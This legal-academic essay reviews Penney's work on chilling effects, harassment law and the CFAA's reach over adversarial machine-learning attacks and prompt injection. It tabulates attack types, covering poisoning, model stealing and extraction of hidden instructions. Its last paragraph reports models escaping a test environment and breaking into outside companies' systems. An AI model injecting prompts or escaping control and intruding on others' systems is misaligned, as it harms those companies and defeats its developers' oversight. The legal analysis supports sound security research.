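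Private abusers can have similar effects. Someone opened a Twitter account in the name of the novelist Stephanie Feldman and made her appear to support killing white men. She received daily threats for months, left social media, and became too frightened to promote a book she had edited. Penney links mobs like this to the Texas Heartbeat Act, an abortion law that leaves enforcement to lawsuits by private citizens. He thinks the law invites stalking and harassment as well as legal action.

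According to Penney, false information can also chill, even when it persuades nobody. He relies on the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci, who described how the Turkish government answered protests by flooding the public with contradictory stories. People who could not tell what was true stopped paying attention. Artificial intelligence lets governments do this on a far larger scale. Penney also told Hendrix that US immigration agents had warned protesters that they were now in a database. The warning works whether or not the database exists, because the protesters cannot check.

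### Laws against abuse and the speech of victims

In *When Law Frees Us to Speak*, Danielle Citron, a legal scholar known for her work on online harassment, and Penney (2019) argue that legal protection from abuse might help victims speak again. In their view, women and members of marginalised groups withdraw from the internet when people harass them or expose their private lives. A law against abuse can deter abusers, and it can also teach the public that abuse is wrong, which legal scholars call the law's expressive function. As the norm changes, fewer people join in the abuse and victims have more reason to expect support.

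The common objection is that these laws chill speech themselves. Eugene Volokh, a First Amendment scholar, argued in 2000 that privacy laws amount to a right to stop other people from talking about you. He accepted that exposing someone's secrets can silence them, but still gave priority to the freedom to speak. Harassment laws raise the same problem, because people who are unsure whether their criticism counts as harassment may keep it to themselves.

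Citron and Penney reject the idea that one side's gain must be the other's loss. They made the same argument about social media companies in a later essay, "Empowering Speech by Moderating It". A *Journal of Free Speech Law* post on the Volokh Conspiracy blog reprinted the essay's introduction, which calls the zero-sum view of moderation a myth.

The Supreme Court faced this conflict in *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023). It overturned the conviction of a man who had sent a musician a long series of frightening messages, and held that the state had to prove he was at least reckless about how threatening they were. The majority wanted to avoid deterring lawful speech. Penney argues that the Court ignored the chill on the victim, who cancelled concerts and gave up her singing career. He overstates this, because the majority did describe her fear and her cancelled performances, but he is right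 that it did not weigh them as a loss of speech.

Penney's theory helps somewhat with such conflicts. If personal threats chill most, a stalker chills his victim's speech more than a general statute chills any one bystander's. But a statute applies to everyone, and a slight chill on millions of people could add up to more lost speech than a severe chill on a few. Comparing the two requires data on both. Citron and Penney's work includes some empirical research on how a harassment law affects women's expression, but not enough to show which loss is greater.

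Their 2025 essay is about *Dobbs*, the 2022 Supreme Court ruling that ended the constitutional right to abortion. In the Hendrix interview, Penney said they had used Google searches and Wikipedia traffic to show a chilling effect associated with the decision. He linked the effect to both the new restrictions on abortion and new threats to online privacy.

The case matters because people had good reason to fear prosecution, unlike Wikipedia's readers in 2013. That also makes it impossible to tell from this case which of the three accounts is right, since someone who avoided searching for abortion pills might have feared prosecution, exposure or the disapproval of people around her. The timing complicates the analysis too, because a draft of the ruling leaked in May 2022, seven weeks before the Court issued it, and both events sent many people online to read about abortion. One advantage of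 Google's data over Wikipedia's is that researchers can use them to compare states that banned abortion with states that did not.

### The book's reforms

Penney bases his proposed reforms on the four factors. He would restrict surveillance, make laws and data practices clearer, curb personal threats, and limit the power of governments and large companies. He also wants courts to change the rules on standing. People who challenge vague speech laws can get into court fairly easily, and Penney would extend the same treatment to people chilled by surveillance or harassment.

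Penney would also expand anti-SLAPP laws, which let a defendant have an abusive lawsuit thrown out early, so that victims of targeted surveillance and harassment could sue more easily. Laws that now protect speakers by stopping lawsuits would then also enable new ones, some of them over speech. A carelessly drafted version could give powerful people another way to threaten their critics.

Hendrix asked whether the first three reforms were possible without the fourth. Penney largely agreed that they were not, and said that reform had to begin by curbing both big technology companies and big government. He did not say how a weaker government would break up the companies.

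### Reception and possible tests

Reviews have been favorable so far. Chen (2026) praises Penney's use of social science and strongly recommends the book in *Book review*, written for the Edinburgh law journal *SCRIPTed*. Chen's one criticism is that the book relies heavily on American cases, although technology crosses borders. The book discusses Chinese surveillance and European rules for platforms, but Chen wanted more on how online chilling effects develop as they spread globally.

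Penney gave a partial answer in the Hendrix interview a month later. He said courts in Canada, Britain, Europe and Asia had adopted the American idea of a chilling effect along with its faults, so his criticism applied there too. That may be true of legal doctrine, but it does not establish whether people in other countries conform as readily as Americans, or to the same kinds of norm.

The largest discussion of the book was the February symposium. The Virginia Journal of Law & Technology's *Summer 2025 Issue* page announced it as a celebration of the book, with comments from more than ten scholars planned for the special issue. Several participants came from the Berkman Klein Center (2026). The event shows that the book interests people in Penney's field, but it was not set up to test the book against hostile critics.

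Such a test would be useful because the theory is hard to disprove in its present form. Silence, agreement with the majority, and extreme speech by a member of an extreme group all count as conformity. A researcher who chooses the relevant group after seeing the results can therefore explain almost any behavior as conformity.

Researchers could test Penney's account by first asking people which group they identify with and what they think it expects, then telling a random half that someone is watching them. If the watched half did not move towards the norms they had named, that would count against his account. His claim that threats compound is easier to test. Penney writes in the book's introduction that several threats together will "necessarily" chill more than one, so an experiment in which a vague law added nothing to the effect of surveillance would be evidence against this claim.

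Penney's ranking of threats is harder to prove wrong. According to Chen, the book quantifies the four factors and finds that personal threats chill most. But in Penney's 2017 survey, untargeted government surveillance also ranked near the top. He can attribute this to the government's power, but with four factors to choose from, he could explain most rankings after the fact. To test his account, he would have to set the factors' weights first and then predict the results of a new survey.

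Conformity can also be good. The people who lied less in front of a pair of eyes were conforming, and so are Chen's passengers at a bus stop, who queue although no law requires it. Penney accepts that some chilling effects are good, and he judges them partly by how they affect the balance of power in a society. His work with Citron depends on conformity, since a law can change a norm only if people follow the new norm.

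Cruel but lawful posts are the hardest case. A harassment law that leads people to stop writing them also has a chilling effect. Citron and Penney would accept losing those posts if the people they targeted began to speak again, but Volokh would not.

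## Law and human rights in attacks on machine-learning systems

Penney has written about hacking law since 2020. He came to it through Citizen Lab's research on companies that sell governments tools to censor and spy. Vague hacking laws can deter people from looking for security flaws, much as vague harassment laws can silence lawful critics.

### From internet filters to machine learning

The lab's Netsweeper investigation showed how much a vendor's design choices matter. *Advancing Human-Rights-By-Design In The Dual-Use Technology Industry* (Penney, McKune and colleagues, 2018) reports that internet providers used Netsweeper's filters to block news about Rohingya refugees, and that the filters classed the World Health Organization's website as pornography. A preset category called "Alternative Lifestyles" made it easier to block gay rights groups and information about HIV. Customers could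 also block every website from a given country at once.

The article proposed human rights by design as a remedy, modelling the idea on privacy by design, which European data protection law requires. A filtering company would leave out the country-blocking feature, and makers of equipment that inspects internet traffic would stop operators from using it to insert spyware.

Design can't fully prevent abuse, because a filter that lets a school block pornography also lets a government block anything it labels pornography. Penney and colleagues therefore also recommended that governments attach conditions to research grants and public purchasing, pay more attention to human rights when licensing exports, and make it easier for foreign victims to sue in domestic courts. Companies had mostly answered criticism with vague statements, denial or silence. Citizen Lab also lists a submission calling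 for the Canadian government to address the harm that Canadian-made technology does abroad.

### How securing a system can harm people

Adversarial machine learning is the study of how people can attack and defend machine-learning systems. Its researchers usually call anyone who interferes with a system an attacker. In *Politics of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020), Albert, Penney, Schneier and Ram Shankar Siva Kumar, a security researcher at Microsoft, objected that the "attacker" may be a protester or an academic. People often have no say in whether a government or company uses such a system on them. Interfering with it may be their only way to resist or investigate it, and better defences take that option away.

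Their main example is facial recognition. One kind of attack reveals whether a particular photo was in a system's training data, which could help someone sue a company for using their picture. Another makes faces unrecognisable to the software, so a photographer can publish pictures of a protest without exposing the people in them. The paper also defends attacks that expose how a model makes decisions, since these may be the only way to find out whether a lender's software uses race or gender.

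The authors also describe an arms race in which protesters cover their faces and the state improves its software to recognise them anyway. The protesters find better disguises, and the state eventually switches to scanning irises or analysing how people walk. An engineer could defend each step as an ordinary security fix, but the result is more intrusive surveillance. The authors admit that the scenario may seem far-fetched.

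Defences can also protect the people in the data. The same kind of attack that lets a protester find out whether a company used their photo could let a stranger find out that someone was a hospital patient. Whether a defence does harm depends on who runs the system and what it is for, and the paper gives no rule for deciding hard cases. It recommends that security practitioners find out how customers will use the systems they protect.

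The paper's proposals for vendors come largely from the spyware debate. Under these proposals, vendors would follow the United Nations' principles on business and human rights, turn away governments with poor human rights records, and refuse to help clients harden a system against protesters. They would also build in features that log how customers use a system and what attacks it faces, or that disable it when they detect misuse. Logging could backfire, because a log of attacks on a police system would also record protesters' attempts to evade it.

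Albert and colleagues concede that voluntary practices in the spyware industry had struggled to overcome structured human rights violations. Yet all their recommendations are for vendors and practitioners, and none includes the conditions on funding and exports that Penney had supported in 2018.

### The anti-hacking statute and eight kinds of attack

In *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (2020), Siva Kumar, Penney and the same two colleagues examined the researchers' own legal position. Congress passed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US federal anti-hacking statute, in 1984 and has expanded it since. It carries criminal penalties and lets victims sue if they meet certain conditions, such as a loss of at least $5,000.

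Two prohibitions in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act matter most here. Section 1030(a)(2)(C) covers anyone who obtains information by intentionally accessing a computer "without authorization" or in a way that "exceeds authorized access". Section 1030(a)(5)(A) covers anyone who intentionally damages a computer by knowingly transmitting a program, information, code or command. Both apply to "protected" computers, which in practice means almost any computer connected to the internet.

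Courts disagreed about when a permitted user exceeds authorized access. Under the broad reading, a user did so by using the computer for an improper purpose, usually by breaking a workplace policy or a website's terms of service. Under the narrow reading, the user had to get past a technical barrier to reach information that was off limits for any purpose. The 2020 paper counted four federal appeals courts for the broad reading and three for the narrow one. Ohm, in *The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act After Van Buren*, counts three for each because he leaves out the First Circuit.

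Siva Kumar and colleagues then imagined a researcher who pays for an online machine-learning service. The service's terms, based on Google's, ban reverse engineering, disruption, permanent copies and derivative works. The table shows whether they thought each attack would break the law.

| Attack | Effect | Obtaining information, narrow reading | Obtaining information, broad reading | Causing damage |
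|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | The system gives a wrong answer | No | No | No |
| Model inversion | Private features of the training data leak | No | Possible | No |
| Membership inference | The attacker learns whether a record was in the training data | No | Possible | No |
| Model stealing | The attacker obtains a working copy | No | Possible | No |
| Reprogramming | The system does a task its maker did not intend | No | Yes | Yes |
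| Poisoning | The system learns from corrupted data | No | Possible | Yes |
| Supply chain | The customer receives a compromised model | Yes | Yes | Possible |
| Software dependencies | The attacker exploits ordinary software flaws | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The choice of reading changes the answer for five attacks. Two of them, reprogramming and poisoning, would still count as damage under the narrow reading, so it completely clears only model inversion, membership inference and model stealing. These three include the kinds of attack that *Politics of Adversarial Machine Learning* defends as ways to hold companies to account.

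The narrow and broad readings can lead to different results for model stealing. Researchers had copied models hosted by companies including Microsoft, IBM and Google with over 80% accuracy, for less than $3. On the narrow reading, they would break no law, because they send permitted queries and infer the model from the answers without bypassing any barrier. On the broad reading, a court could find that the copy violates the terms of service, which forbid reverse engineering and derivative works, or that the terms do not cover what a customer infers from legitimate answers. The damage provision would not apply, because the original model still works.

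The reverse-engineering argument looks strained, because the term in question bans extracting source code, and a copied model can imitate the original's behaviour without revealing its code. But businesses do worry about model stealing. Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, asked 28 organisations which attack would hurt them most. Six chose model stealing, the second most common answer after poisoning, which ten chose.

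The table is less convincing on reprogramming. The authors say that evasion causes no damage because it only tricks the system into giving a wrong answer, but reprogramming can also leave the model unchanged. Three of them took a narrower view in 2024, writing that repurposing a system could count as damage if it affected other users.

### Terms of service and honest researchers

Siva Kumar and colleagues argued that the narrow reading would improve security. Most users never read terms of service, and a clause will not stop a criminal who is ready to steal a model. Researchers are the people most likely to read and obey the terms, so broad terms deter people who would report a flaw but not those who would exploit it. The authors called this "a legalistic form of security theater". Companies that suffered real losses could still sue for breach of contract.

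The paper cited *Sandvig v. Sessions*, a case in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia in which academics challenged the CFAA before starting their research. They planned to give employment websites false information, against the sites' terms, to test for race and gender discrimination. In 2020 the court found that this would not be a crime under the statute. The case shows that some researchers took the risk seriously enough to sue, but the paper did not measure how many others abandoned their projects.

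The authors also expected companies to build better technical defences once they could no longer rely on their terms. This expectation conflicts with *Politics of Adversarial Machine Learning*, in which the same four people warned that better defences can shut out protesters and auditors. A narrow statute protects researchers from lawsuits but cannot help them if the company makes its system impossible to test.

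### Van Buren and the WhatsApp case

The Supreme Court addressed the split in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a Georgia police sergeant, had searched a police database for a licence plate so that he could sell the information to a man who was secretly working with investigators. He was allowed to use the database, but only for police work. The Court held, six to three, that he had not exceeded his authorized access. It asked whether the "gates" to an area of the computer were up or down for him, regardless of his purpose.

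Penney and his co-authors had predicted this outcome and part of the reasoning. They had warned that the broad reading would make criminals of ordinary internet users, and the majority raised the same concern about people who embellish a dating profile. But the narrow reading that Penney and his co-authors favoured required a technical barrier. The Court declined to adopt that requirement, and left open in a footnote whether limits set by a contract or policy could also count.

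Ohm expects courts to find liability rarely, if ever, on terms of service alone, because such terms usually restrict how people use information rather than which parts of a computer they may enter. If he is right, the answer for model stealing has moved from "possible" to nearly "no". But he thinks a letter telling a particular user to stop should count as a gate, since the law already gives force to passwords. A company could then send such a letter to a researcher whose audit it disliked. In *Gates of Computer Trespass*, Zhao (2023) criticises the Court for never defining a gate and proposes a test that covers both code-based barriers and user authentication.

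In *Platforms, Encryption, and the CFAA*, Penney and Schneier (2022) examined these questions through a lawsuit about spyware. WhatsApp and Facebook sued NSO Group, an Israeli company, in 2019. Researchers had linked the company's spyware to the surveillance of activists and journalists. Many experts criticised the suit, but Penney and Schneier defended it with a theory of "network trespass", under which the alleged attack on WhatsApp's encrypted network was itself a violation. They argued that courts should work out where a system begins and ends, and consider a barrier's purpose before deciding whether getting around it is illegal.

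In December 2024 Judge Phyllis Hamilton ruled for WhatsApp, finding that NSO had violated the CFAA, and in May 2025 a jury awarded $167 million for the hacking of more than 1,000 people (Manfield, *Surveillance Without Remedy*, 2025). The judge later cut the award to about $4 million and issued a permanent injunction, and NSO appealed. The appeal was pending in May 2026, when the Knight First Amendment Institute filed a brief on the threat to free expression and the press (Knight Institute, *WhatsApp v. NSO Group*, 2026).

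Penney and Schneier were right that the claim could succeed, but the ruling was a poor test of their theory. Techdirt's *Federal Judge Says NSO Group Violated CFAA* notes that NSO had refused to hand over its source code, so the court had to accept WhatsApp's account. The suit produced a binding order, which a voluntary code of conduct could not, but any damages would go to WhatsApp, not to the people NSO's spyware had targeted.

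### Prompt injection and the "areas" of a language model

Prompt injection is input that makes a language model act against its designer's instructions. It can produce forbidden content, leak private data or disrupt a service. In *Ignore Safety Directions. Violate the CFAA?*, which won the workshop award in 2024, Siva Kumar, Albert and Penney asked whether prompt injection is hacking. They concluded that there is a reasonable case for liability, even when the person is testing the system in good faith.

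Good faith is a weak defence because liability under the statute depends on whether someone intended to gain access, and courts generally do not require an intention to cause harm. A researcher who gets past a login is therefore liable, even if she plans to report the flaw, unless the company authorised the test beforehand.

Most people who test chatbots already have an account, so the question is whether they exceed their authorized access. In *Van Buren*, the Court spoke of "areas" of a computer, such as files, folders and databases. A chatbot has an input box, hidden instructions from the provider, safety filters and the model, and nobody has settled which of these are separate areas.

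The Court's wording supports two answers to whether a user could be liable for extracting private training data. Some passages suggest that a person must enter a forbidden area, and a user who only types into the input box never leaves the area open to her. Siva Kumar, Albert and Penney compare her to a thief who stands outside a closed door and tricks the person inside into revealing a secret. Other passages suggest that obtaining information located in an off-limits area is enough, however the user gets it. On that reading, she could be liable.

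The second reading fits the provider's hidden instructions better than it fits training data. The instructions are a separate text that the company withholds, but traces of a model's training are spread across its internal numbers, so there is no separate part to mark as off limits. The paper suggests that treating a model as one large database would widen liability. It seems more likely to narrow it, because a user with permission to search the whole database, as Van Buren had, has no closed area to enter.

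Liability for damage does not depend on which areas of a computer the attacker may access. Courts have mostly held that disclosing information is not damage, so an attack that only extracts data should fall outside section 1030(a)(5)(A). An attack that interrupts the service or corrupts its answers to other users would probably cause damage. In *Pulte Homes*, an appeals court found that a union caused damage under the statute when its campaign of calls and emails disrupted a company's systems.

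In indirect prompt injection, an innocent user asks the model to read a website or email that contains the harmful input. This is harder to fit into the statute because the user did not intend any intrusion and the attacker may never have accessed the system. *Ignore Prior Instructions*, an article in the *Cornell Policy Review*, argues that a strict reading of *Van Buren* leaves a gap, because the attack can succeed without anyone exceeding their access. The 2024 paper suggests that a court might treat the innocent user as the attacker's tool, but calls this theory novel.

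The paper also considers a free speech defence, since many prompts are plain English. In 2008 Boston's transit authority sued students under the damage provision over a planned conference talk on riding the subway for free. The judge doubted that giving a talk counted as a transmission under the statute, but the case settled without a full opinion. The case for protecting a prompt is weaker than the case for protecting a talk, because the user types a prompt to make a machine act.

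### Kilovaty's broader view

In *When Manipulating AI Is a Crime*, Kilovaty (2024) is more confident that prompt injection can be illegal. He treats a model's content restrictions as a technical barrier to access, so deliberately bypassing them is access without authorization. He compares prompt injection to SQL injection, which makes a database reveal or change restricted records and which the legal scholar Orin Kerr considers illegal. In Kilovaty's view, it makes little difference whether the information was already stored or the model generated it in response to the prompt.

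That difference matters more than Kilovaty allows. SQL injection can reach records that the owner keeps closed, while a user who gets a chatbot to write forbidden instructions may not gain access to anything restricted. Penney and Schneier's test also counts against Kilovaty here, because a filter against bomb-making advice is meant to control what the model writes, not to keep users out of part of a computer. Kilovaty accepts that courts may struggle to tell a real barrier from a "speed bump", and suggests considering the user's intentions and how dangerous the content is. That would restore some of the focus on purpose that the Court rejected in *Van Buren*.

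He would punish only a limited set of attacks, such as those that produce malicious code. In *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity*, a report from a workshop that Siva Kumar helped organise, Musser, Spring and colleagues (2023) advised against new laws even for these attacks. They concluded that many attacks on AI may not involve unauthorized access, and that malicious attacks are probably already illegal under other laws.

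### Protection for good-faith testing

In March 2024 Shayne Longpre and 22 other experts proposed a safe harbor, in which AI companies would promise not to sue good-faith researchers or suspend their accounts. More than 350 people signed a letter in support. Siva Kumar, Albert and Penney backed voluntary safe harbors but also wanted Congress to narrow the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). The Justice Department had announced in 2022 that it would stop prosecuting good-faith researchers, but it can withdraw that policy, which does not bind companies. In February 2024 OpenAI, defending a copyright suit, told a court that *The New York Times* had "hacked" ChatGPT with deceptive prompts. The accusation was not part of a CFAA claim, but researchers could reasonably see it as a warning.

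The protection a safe harbor gives depends on its wording. A promise not to sue binds only the company that makes it, while advance permission to test removes the lack of authorization on which most of these claims depend. Musser and colleagues note that many organisations already reduce the legal risk this way, by inviting outsiders to look for flaws. But the company still decides who may test and how, so it can exclude critics. A change to the statute would protect those critics too.

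*Van Buren* remains the leading authority in 2026. A permitted user does not break the CFAA merely by having an improper purpose, but bypassing a login without permission is illegal. How the statute applies to an account holder who extracts hidden information from a chatbot is still unsettled. In *Prompt Injection Hacking* (July 2026), the lawyers Bush and Gray still called prompt injection an emerging litigation risk.

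AI companies may now face liability under the same statute. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2026) describes how OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, taking about 17,000 actions in under two days. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had compromised three companies' systems during testing. The law firm suggests that a developer that deliberately disables safety guardrails and leaves a model connected to outside networks could be liable for recklessly causing damage. But recklessness is enough only for the damage, and a plaintiff would also have to show that someone at the company intended the access.
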